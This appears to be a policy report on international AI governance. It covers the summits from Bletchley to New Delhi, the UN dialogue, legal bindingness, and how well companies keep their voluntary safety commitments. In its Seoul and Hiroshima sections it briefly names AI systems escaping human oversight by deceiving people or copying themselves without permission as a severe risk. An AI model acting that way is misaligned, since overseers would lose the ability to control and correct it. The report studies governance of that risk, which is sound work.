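# From Principles to Rules in International AI Talks, and What a Single Meeting Could Commit To

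## What separates a principle from a rule?

In international talks on artificial intelligence (AI), governments, often together with the companies that build the systems, try to agree on how to develop the technology safely and who should be responsible for its risks. The current round began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, near London. The Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed there to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about AI risks, and that binding regulation was not a goal of the meeting. Governments have met repeatedly since then and have agreed mostly on principles.

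The British government now wants a firmer agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind one core principle, worded in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its leaders' summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) dates to 27–28 November 2027.

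Most governments could probably readily sign Burnham's sentence, but it is much harder to think of evidence that one of them had broken it. The sentence leaves open which humans must have control, over which systems, and what counts as control. A company that lets a system run unattended for a week could claim to comply because an engineer could switch it off.

A statement of aim like this one, which does not specify who must do what by when, is a principle. A commitment is a promise by named parties to do a stated thing, whether or not any law enforces it. A rule is a commitment precise enough that an outsider can tell whether someone has broken it. The same Downing Street text contains examples of all three. One of Burnham's proposed international guardrails is that developers should be "quick to report incidents", which is a principle because it sets no time limit. The promise that Britain's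 AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami is a commitment, and close to a rule, because anyone can check the date. The government's domestic cyber security bill would create a rule if Parliament passes it, giving providers of essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack and fining those that don't meet its requirements.

### Where governments discuss AI

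Eight forums matter for what follows. They differ a good deal in membership and in the kind of text they can produce.

- The AI summit series consists of the Bletchley meeting and its successors, each with a different host, starting with South Korea and France.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all member states of the United Nations.
- The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct on which leading AI companies agreed to report, as Shamir and Khullar recall in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025).
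- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, drafts guidelines and recommendations that do not legally bind its members.
- The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, and it works under a consensus rule, a procedure that lets any one participating state block a decision.
- The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first legally binding treaty on AI, after negotiations that included 11 non-members, as TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported.
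- The US–China dialogue is a channel between the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models.
- The network of AI safety institutes links the government bodies that test advanced models, whatever their official names.

The names of these institutes change. The British one began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general, not for AI beyond human ability.

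### Political texts and legal texts

A text is binding if it creates a legal duty, which a political commitment does not do, however formal the ceremony. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation".

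A principle differs from a rule in whether the participants intend it to be legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now drafting conclusions on agreements that are not legally binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, introduced the drafting committee's definition: a written agreement between states or international organisations which "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The draft conclusions call those who join such an agreement "participants" and avoid the treaty word "parties". They treat the participants' intention as decisive, and a clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show it, according to Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The clause is not always sufficient because the rest of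 the text can contradict it, for example by setting up a procedure for settling disputes. Some documents are mixed, such as the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which Santalova says disclaims legal force for everything except one provision on mutual assistance.

Diplomats signal through word choice whether they intend a document to be legally binding. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs advises negotiators who want no legal duty to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. It also warns against "will", which is ambiguous, and notes that the United States regards some of its memorandums of understanding as binding.

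A political text can still lead to law. In September 2026 Burnham cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups set principles that each country then put into effect at home, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On that model, countries agree on the aim at the meeting, and their legislatures then write the rules.

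Signing a treaty also differs from ratifying it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature only authenticates the text and shows that a state is willing to continue the process, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Even then, the treaty is not binding until it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. In the meantime, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. States may also agree that signature alone will bind them, and the United Nations convention lets heads of government conclude treaties without producing special authorisation. Under international law, then, leaders at a summit could bind their countries on the spot, though their own constitutions may not let them.

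The Council of Europe's AI convention, the world's first binding AI treaty, shows how long ratification can lag behind signing. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Two years later only the European Union had ratified, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Union's ratification took a European Parliament vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, and then a final decision by its member governments, according to the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. So in September 2026 no state yet had to comply with the convention.

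Portfolio draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but governments gain a good reputation by signing it, and its broad terms force no immediate change at home. The delay in ratification could also have a more ordinary explanation, since ratifying can require parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new legislation, which take time. The delay alone does not show which explanation is right.

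### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text is binding is therefore only one question to ask about it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three measures of how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation means that states are legally bound, so that other states can invoke the procedures and remedies of international law against them. Precision means that the text unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes, and possibly make further rules.

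Each is a matter of degree, and each can vary independently of the others. The examples below follow the assessments of Abbott and colleagues.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (1963) | High | High | Almost none |
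| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, on security in Europe (1975) | None | Moderate to high | Low |

The Helsinki Final Act, which was expressly not law, specified what states should do more exactly than the ozone convention, which was law but stated most of its substantive commitments in general and even hortatory language. A treaty can be so vague that nobody can meaningfully judge compliance. Abbott and colleagues cite the clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that calls on parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. They think such wording is usually deliberate and seldom the result of bad drafting. A domestic court can give a vague standard such as "due care" a definite meaning over the years. Few international bodies have that power,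 so states usually interpret for themselves the vague norms that are meant to restrain them.

A precise rule can change behaviour less than a vague one. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. The vague instruction slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 changes nothing. An exact rule on AI could likewise require only what companies already do. States can also use precision to limit the power they give a third party, such as a court. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precise wording counts towards a high level of legalisation but may indicate a low level of delegation, since the third party has less left to decide. During the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid giving the court broad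 authority.

More legalisation is not necessarily better. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states often prefer softer forms, with less precision, weaker obligation or less delegation. The three measures also leave out whether states comply. Without strong delegation, it is unclear how much legal form affects behaviour. Abbott and colleagues observe only that states' care in framing their agreements suggests they believe legal form matters.

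### Three drafts of one sentence

A simpler test is more practical for judging a summit text. It checks whether the text specifies who acts, what they do, by when, how it is measured, and what follows a breach. The first four parts test precision, and a text that passes them is a rule. The fifth tests whether breaking the rule has consequences. The test doesn't cover obligation, meaning whether the text is legally binding, since a political text can pass all five parts.

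Take the invented principle "frontier models should be tested before release", where a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It fails every part. The tester could be the company, a government or a customer, and any test at all would do. A first draft might supply an actor and an act:

> Each participating government will require every developer in its territory to test each frontier model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and to help make biological weapons before anyone outside the company can use the model.

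This costs a government the freedom to leave testing to the market, and it costs a company the choice of what to test for. It costs almost nothing in secrecy, because the results stay inside the company. That is also its weakness. An outsider cannot see whether the tests took place, the developer decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models, and a government that never passes the necessary law can say that it is still preparing one. A second draft adds a date and a measure:

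> From 1 January 2029, each participating government will require every developer in its territory to give the national AI safety institute access to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it. The institute will run the tests that all participating institutes have agreed on, and will publish the date and the result of each test before release.

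This draft uses a number of operations to replace a judgement about capability with a count of compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. The figure and the dates are only illustrative, and any such threshold will miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Most of the loss of secrecy comes with this draft. The developer has to reveal roughly how much compute it used, from which a rival could estimate its spending. Officials learn of a launch a month ahead and handle a model that thieves would like to have. Governments lose some secrecy too, because good tests for weapons knowledge may draw on classified material, and the institutes must share those tests with one another. They must also keep the tests from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass. The draft limits developers' freedom by delaying a launch for a month, which hurts most when a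 competitor works in a country that has not signed.

The second draft is a rule, though a modest one. It requires tests and publication, and a model that did badly on every test could go on sale the next morning. What it lacks is a consequence for a company or government that ignores it. A third draft keeps the second and adds:

> If a developer releases such a model without these tests, its government will order the developer to withdraw the model within 14 days, until the institute has tested it. If the government gives no such order, any participant may ask a panel of three other institutes to establish the facts. The panel will publish its findings within 60 days, and participants may then exclude the model from public contracts.

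All five parts now have an answer. The new burden falls mainly on governments. A signatory can no longer choose to excuse a national champion or a military supplier, and it must let foreign officials examine how it applied its own law. The sentence on the panel delegates a little authority, and for some states it may be the hardest to accept. The remedy also has gaps. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), an order to withdraw the model will not remove the copies that other people have already downloaded.

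All three drafts use "will", the verb the American guidance warns against, so their legal status is uncertain. Adding a sentence stating that the text is not legally binding would normally settle this without changing any answer in the five-part test. The participants could then start on the January date without waiting for ratifications, although each government would still need power under its own law to make a company hand over an unreleased model.

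## What have AI summits and dialogues agreed so far?

No AI summit has yet produced a text that passes all five parts of that test. The closest is a set of promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Governments have signed broader statements, but those signed since Seoul deal less with safety and set no deadlines.

### Bletchley and Hiroshima, 2023

The European Union supported the Bletchley Declaration alongside the 28 countries, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The text, published by the UK Government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

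The declaration is much less clear about what the participants meant to do about this. Its strongest verb is "resolve", which it uses for intensifying their cooperation, supporting a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and keeping up a global dialogue. Each country would build its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances, and would act on the risks "as appropriate". The only future event with a date is another meeting in 2024. The declaration fails every part of the test, and it is hard to imagine how a participant could break it. It mattered mainly because the United States and China had endorsed the same description of the risk.

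On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies met to discuss testing models. China was not part of the group. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of bringing governments together with the developers in their countries. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

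The G7 had published a more detailed document two days before Bletchley opened. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for companies as "voluntary guidance". Some are quite specific. Developers should test their systems at several points before release for the ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks and copy themselves. They should also publish a report on every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The action on incidents is vaguer. Companies should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, with no deadline or named recipient.

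The code nearly always uses "should" and is addressed to companies in general. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to the code. The governments themselves promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others, and gave no date. The leaders set a deadline only for their own ministers, whom they asked for a work plan by the end of 2023. Anyone could have checked whether the ministers met that deadline, but it was for a planning document and required nothing of developers.

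### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The companies included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Others joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) describes a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough. A company first assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close each model is to crossing them. It then explains which safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds. If no safeguards can, the company must not develop or deploy the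 model. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining these steps by the next summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025.

The duty to publish passes four parts of the five-part test. The companies are named, the act is publication, there is a date, and any outsider can look for the document. It is therefore a rule as this report uses the term, although the companies took it on voluntarily and face no consequences for ignoring it. The next section covers whether they kept it.

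The promise to hold back a dangerous model sounds stronger but is harder to check, because each company writes its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. If a company promises not to release a model that gives "substantial" help to someone making a nerve agent, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken that promise without knowing how much help counts as substantial. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they don't specify who makes the assessment. Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly, and they may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk.

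These exceptions are defensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a nerve agent could itself be dangerous. But they let each company decide, when it writes its framework, how precise the most important promise will be.

### What the ministers promised on thresholds

Governments could have closed this gap by agreeing on thresholds for every company, and in Seoul they started to. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union identify two kinds of AI ability that could pose severe risks. The first is the ability to give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The second is a system's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

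The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This is the only deadline on AI safety that governments set for themselves in any of the summit texts, and it is weak because the ministers only hoped to have proposals ready for consideration by then.

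The British government presented this as a firmer commitment. Its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, and quoted Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, as saying that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds". In their paragraph, the ministers promised to identify thresholds rather than set them, and did not call them shared. The press release later describes the proposals as an ambition, however.

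The summit texts contain no sign that governments finished this work. Neither the Paris statement of February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration a year later mentions thresholds or proposals for them. The Paris signatories only commended the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". Officials may have drafted proposals and never published them. That would be compatible with what the ministers wrote, because they had not specified who would draft the proposals, who would receive them or whether the public would see them. An outsider therefore can't establish that anyone broke a promise, but there is still no agreed threshold that a regulator or a company could apply.

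China attended the Seoul summit and took part in the ministers' discussion, but it did not sign their statement. A Chinese company did accept the corresponding commitments for companies on severe risks.

Soft wording sometimes led to action. In an annex to their declaration, the leaders in Seoul expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. That wording is no firmer than the language on thresholds, yet a network of AI safety institutes now exists, probably because several governments had already created such institutes, which could begin to cooperate without settling any disputed question. By contrast, to agree on a threshold, governments would have had to decide how much risk is too much.

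### Paris and New Delhi

Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris for the third summit in the series. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025), although Britain had started the series.

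The Paris statement covers many more topics than the earlier texts. Its priorities include access to AI, employment, market concentration and energy use, while safety takes up part of one paragraph near the end. The signatories "recognize the need" for dialogue and shared knowledge and "look forward" to a list of later conferences, but the statement sets no deadlines. Its most concrete item is a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, which nine countries had already launched. The text reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists them as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. This item reports something already done and places no duty on the other signatories.

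The two governments that had previously refused endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted 88 endorsements shortly after the meeting, and the list of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92. The endorsers are 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

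This widely supported declaration is worded very cautiously. It is fairly short, yet it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes to discussing safety is a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which participants recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. Six times they "take note" of a charter, playbook or platform, which means they acknowledge that it exists but do not promise to follow it.

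India put development and access at the centre of the New Delhi declaration, but the text is as weak on those subjects as it is on safety. Participants recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable and take note of a "voluntary and non-binding" charter on spreading them. They did not specify which country would provide computing power, how much, or when. The differing priorities of rich and poor states come up again in the discussion of funding.

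Companies again promised more than governments did. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Nolan describes them, companies would publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help policymakers study the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also test their models more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists 11 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Indian developers. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere.

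The commitments specify who acts and roughly what they do. The published accounts give no date and no standard for how much a company must disclose, so a single page of usage statistics might be enough. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these commitments do not address whether a company may release a dangerous model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that participants had urgently discussed national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

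### The UN Global Dialogue

All the meetings so far were open only to invited governments. The United Nations has since created a forum for every member state. In September 2024, its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set one up. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, settled the design and established two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

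The Panel's 40 members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and the Panel presents a summary report to the Dialogue once a year. The resolution requires this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", as quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, so the Panel may tell governments how likely a harm is but not which rule to adopt. Its members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). One of their warnings, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, was that the proof governments want before they regulate may arrive only when it is too late to act.

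The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, and the organisers also received over 1,500 written submissions. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text negotiated by governments. The mandate did not require a negotiated text, since the United Nations describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share best practices, and neither task requires a decision. Some 170 states could also hardly have negotiated a text in two days, because delegations bargain over each sentence. If they want everyone's agreement, the most reluctant government largely determines the wording. A summary can record a disagreement without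 resolving it, because no government has to accept the chairs' wording as its own. For the same reason, it commits no government to anything. Xinhua reported that the Dialogue had "called for" an inclusive system of governance, but this was what speakers wanted, not a call the states had adopted.

The organisers regard participation as the main achievement. Egriselda López, one of the co-chairs, said the meeting had shown that an inclusive and universal platform can make a difference, and her colleague Rein Tammsaar called it an effort to reduce fragmentation (Donmez, 2026). Participation matters because many of the states in Geneva have had no part in the G7 or the OECD, and a rule meant to apply worldwide will eventually need their cooperation. Scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! see the Dialogue as a place where countries can compare national and regional approaches and perhaps make them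 compatible.

The same scholars found little common ground in what governments said. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not. Delegates often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The Dialogue could not easily take up the military side of that question because it deals only with civilian AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in Geneva that the same models and chips are already being used on the battlefield. The scholars think universal access to AI is the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

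Others doubt that the United Nations can currently produce rules at all. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, told an audience in Geneva that same week that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". She therefore urged governments and companies to adopt safeguards for children without waiting for a global framework, and said that groups of countries could together shape the rules in the meantime.

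The two readings are compatible. The Dialogue gave many states a hearing but has not yet obliged any of them to do anything. Whether the hearing was worthwhile depends on how a smaller group or a later session uses what those states said.

### Broader and weaker since Seoul

The table lists the texts by date. The last column shows which parts of the five-part test each text passes: who acts, what they do, by when, how it is measured, and what happens after a breach.

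| Text | Who joined | Main verbs | Deadline | Follow-up | Parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Issued by the G7 for companies to adopt | "call on", "should" | None for companies | Monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD | What, for some actions |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" | None | Another meeting in 2024 | None |
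| Seoul leaders' declaration and annex (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | "affirm", "support", "intend" | None | A network on AI safety science | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not sign | "recognize", "plan to" | Proposals on thresholds before Paris, as an "ambition" | Summit in France | Who; by when, in part |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | "undertake", "will", "commit not to" | Safety framework by the Paris summit | Public updates by each company | All but consequences, for publishing a framework |
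| Paris statement (February 2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; the US and Britain refused | "recognize", "note", "look forward" | None | A list of later conferences | None |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | "recognize", "take note" | None | None named | None |
| New Delhi company commitments (February 2026) | At least 11 companies | Publish usage data; strengthen testing | None reported | None reported | Who and what |
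| UN Global Dialogue (July 2026) | Nearly 170 states attended; nobody signed | No negotiated text | None | Scientific Panel; New York session in May 2027 | No text to test |

The texts became more precise from Bletchley to Seoul, then less so. In those six months, governments moved from describing danger in general terms to naming two kinds of dangerous capability and setting a target date for proposals. After Seoul, each text involved more states but said less about safety, and the deadlines disappeared. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, also describes a shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its real-world impact in New Delhi. None of the texts in the table specifies consequences for a breach.

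The growing number of states that had to agree seems to explain only part of why the texts became weaker. Bletchley had almost the same number of participants as the ministers' statement in Seoul, but its text was much vaguer. China signed the first and stayed out of the second, which suggests that who takes part may matter more than how many do. The subject also changed with the host, because France and India each wanted a summit about more than safety. The position of the United States changed as well. Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, infers from the American endorsement in New Delhi that the administration may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. If that is right, firmer wording would probably have lost the American signature, regardless of how many other states signed.

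The next summit in the Bletchley series will be in Geneva in 2027, according to the Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups. That summit and the UN session in New York give governments at least two chances before the Manchester G20 to return to the thresholds that their ministers planned to identify in 2024.

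## Are voluntary AI promises kept, and how do some become law?

Outsiders can find public evidence that AI companies kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The companies may have kept others without publishing anything about them. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 12 had published the promised safety framework by late 2025.

### The White House promises of 2023

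The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated images and reporting publicly on what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text of the commitments. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

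The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Companies also did better on some promises than on others. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would probably want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the American government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute test their models.

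Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because they also report that no company scored above 66.7%, and with 11 zeros the average cannot be higher than about 21%.

Even 17% may be too harsh, because undisclosed work scores zero and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Other scores are probably too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% for labelling AI-generated content, but those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 83.9%. Where a promise was vaguely worded, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on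 its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This gap does not show that membership makes companies keep their promises, because the six are among the largest developers, and the promises suited their business better than that of a company like Salesforce, which mostly builds products on top of models. Membership also directly earned most of them one of the 30 points, for sharing information about risks. Companies that signed in July 2023 likewise scored higher than those that signed that September, 69.0% to 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the text. Their study does not measure what any company would have done without the promise.

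### The frameworks promised in Seoul

It is much easier to check whether a company published a document. In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed only four companies with a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, and more than half of these frameworks were announced during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The pledge probably led some companies to write a framework, since its deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025.

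Not all of the companies' frameworks resulted from the Seoul pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the pledge as drawing on frameworks that those two companies and Google DeepMind already had.

Eight of the 20 signatories had still published nothing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This broke a rule, but they faced no penalty. The eight were all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai) and five companies from elsewhere.

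The 12 companies that kept their promise to publish gave very different amounts of detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All the scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by wording so vague that a reader often cannot predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline with commitments too vague for anyone to show later that it broke them. The study assessed only the texts, so the scores do not show whether staff follow the frameworks when a launch is due.

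### Reports on the Hiroshima code

In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting scheme for the G7's code of conduct. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. The first deadline was 15 April 2025. That month the OECD published responses from 19 companies, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

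Participation then stopped growing. More than a year later, on 4 May 2026, the number of organisations with a published report was still 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by CAIDP, an American civil society group. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in June 2026 and encouraged organisations to respond by 1 September to be included in its next review.

Nobody can turn the figure of 25 into a compliance rate, because the scheme is open to any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI and there is no list of those that ought to report. The reports show which organisations were willing to answer questions in public and how they describe their own work. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

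### A promise that its maker withdrew

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the model for many later frameworks, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models became dangerous faster than it could build adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

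Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer would achieve little if others carried on, and might let the least careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish roadmaps for its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

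Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Time that he welcomed the risk reports. However, he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never reach a point at which anyone raised the alarm. The new condition also allows Anthropic to continue when rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

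Anthropic is probably right that its pause alone would not have stopped the development of dangerous models. But if that is why it changed its policy, the same reason applies to every developer, and no company's private promise to stop can be relied on once stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's argument is also a good argument for a rule that covers its competitors. One company's case doesn't show that promises to pause always fail, and because Anthropic rewrote its policy openly, outsiders could at least see the change.

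### How company frameworks became law

Legislators in Europe and the United States have turned the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. This happened in stages, and at each stage someone adopted an existing text.

1. **One company writes down its practice.** Anthropic did so in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Each chose its own thresholds and could change them at will.
2. **Companies promise the same thing together.** The Seoul commitments of May 2024 described what a framework should contain and set a date. Developers that had never written one now had to explain its absence.
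3. **A regulator accepts the practice as a way to obey a general law.** The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, without much detail on how. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the detail, and its safety chapter asks each company for a framework with risk levels and matching safeguards. Companies need not sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, which carries fines.
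4. **A legislature makes the framework itself compulsory.** California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.
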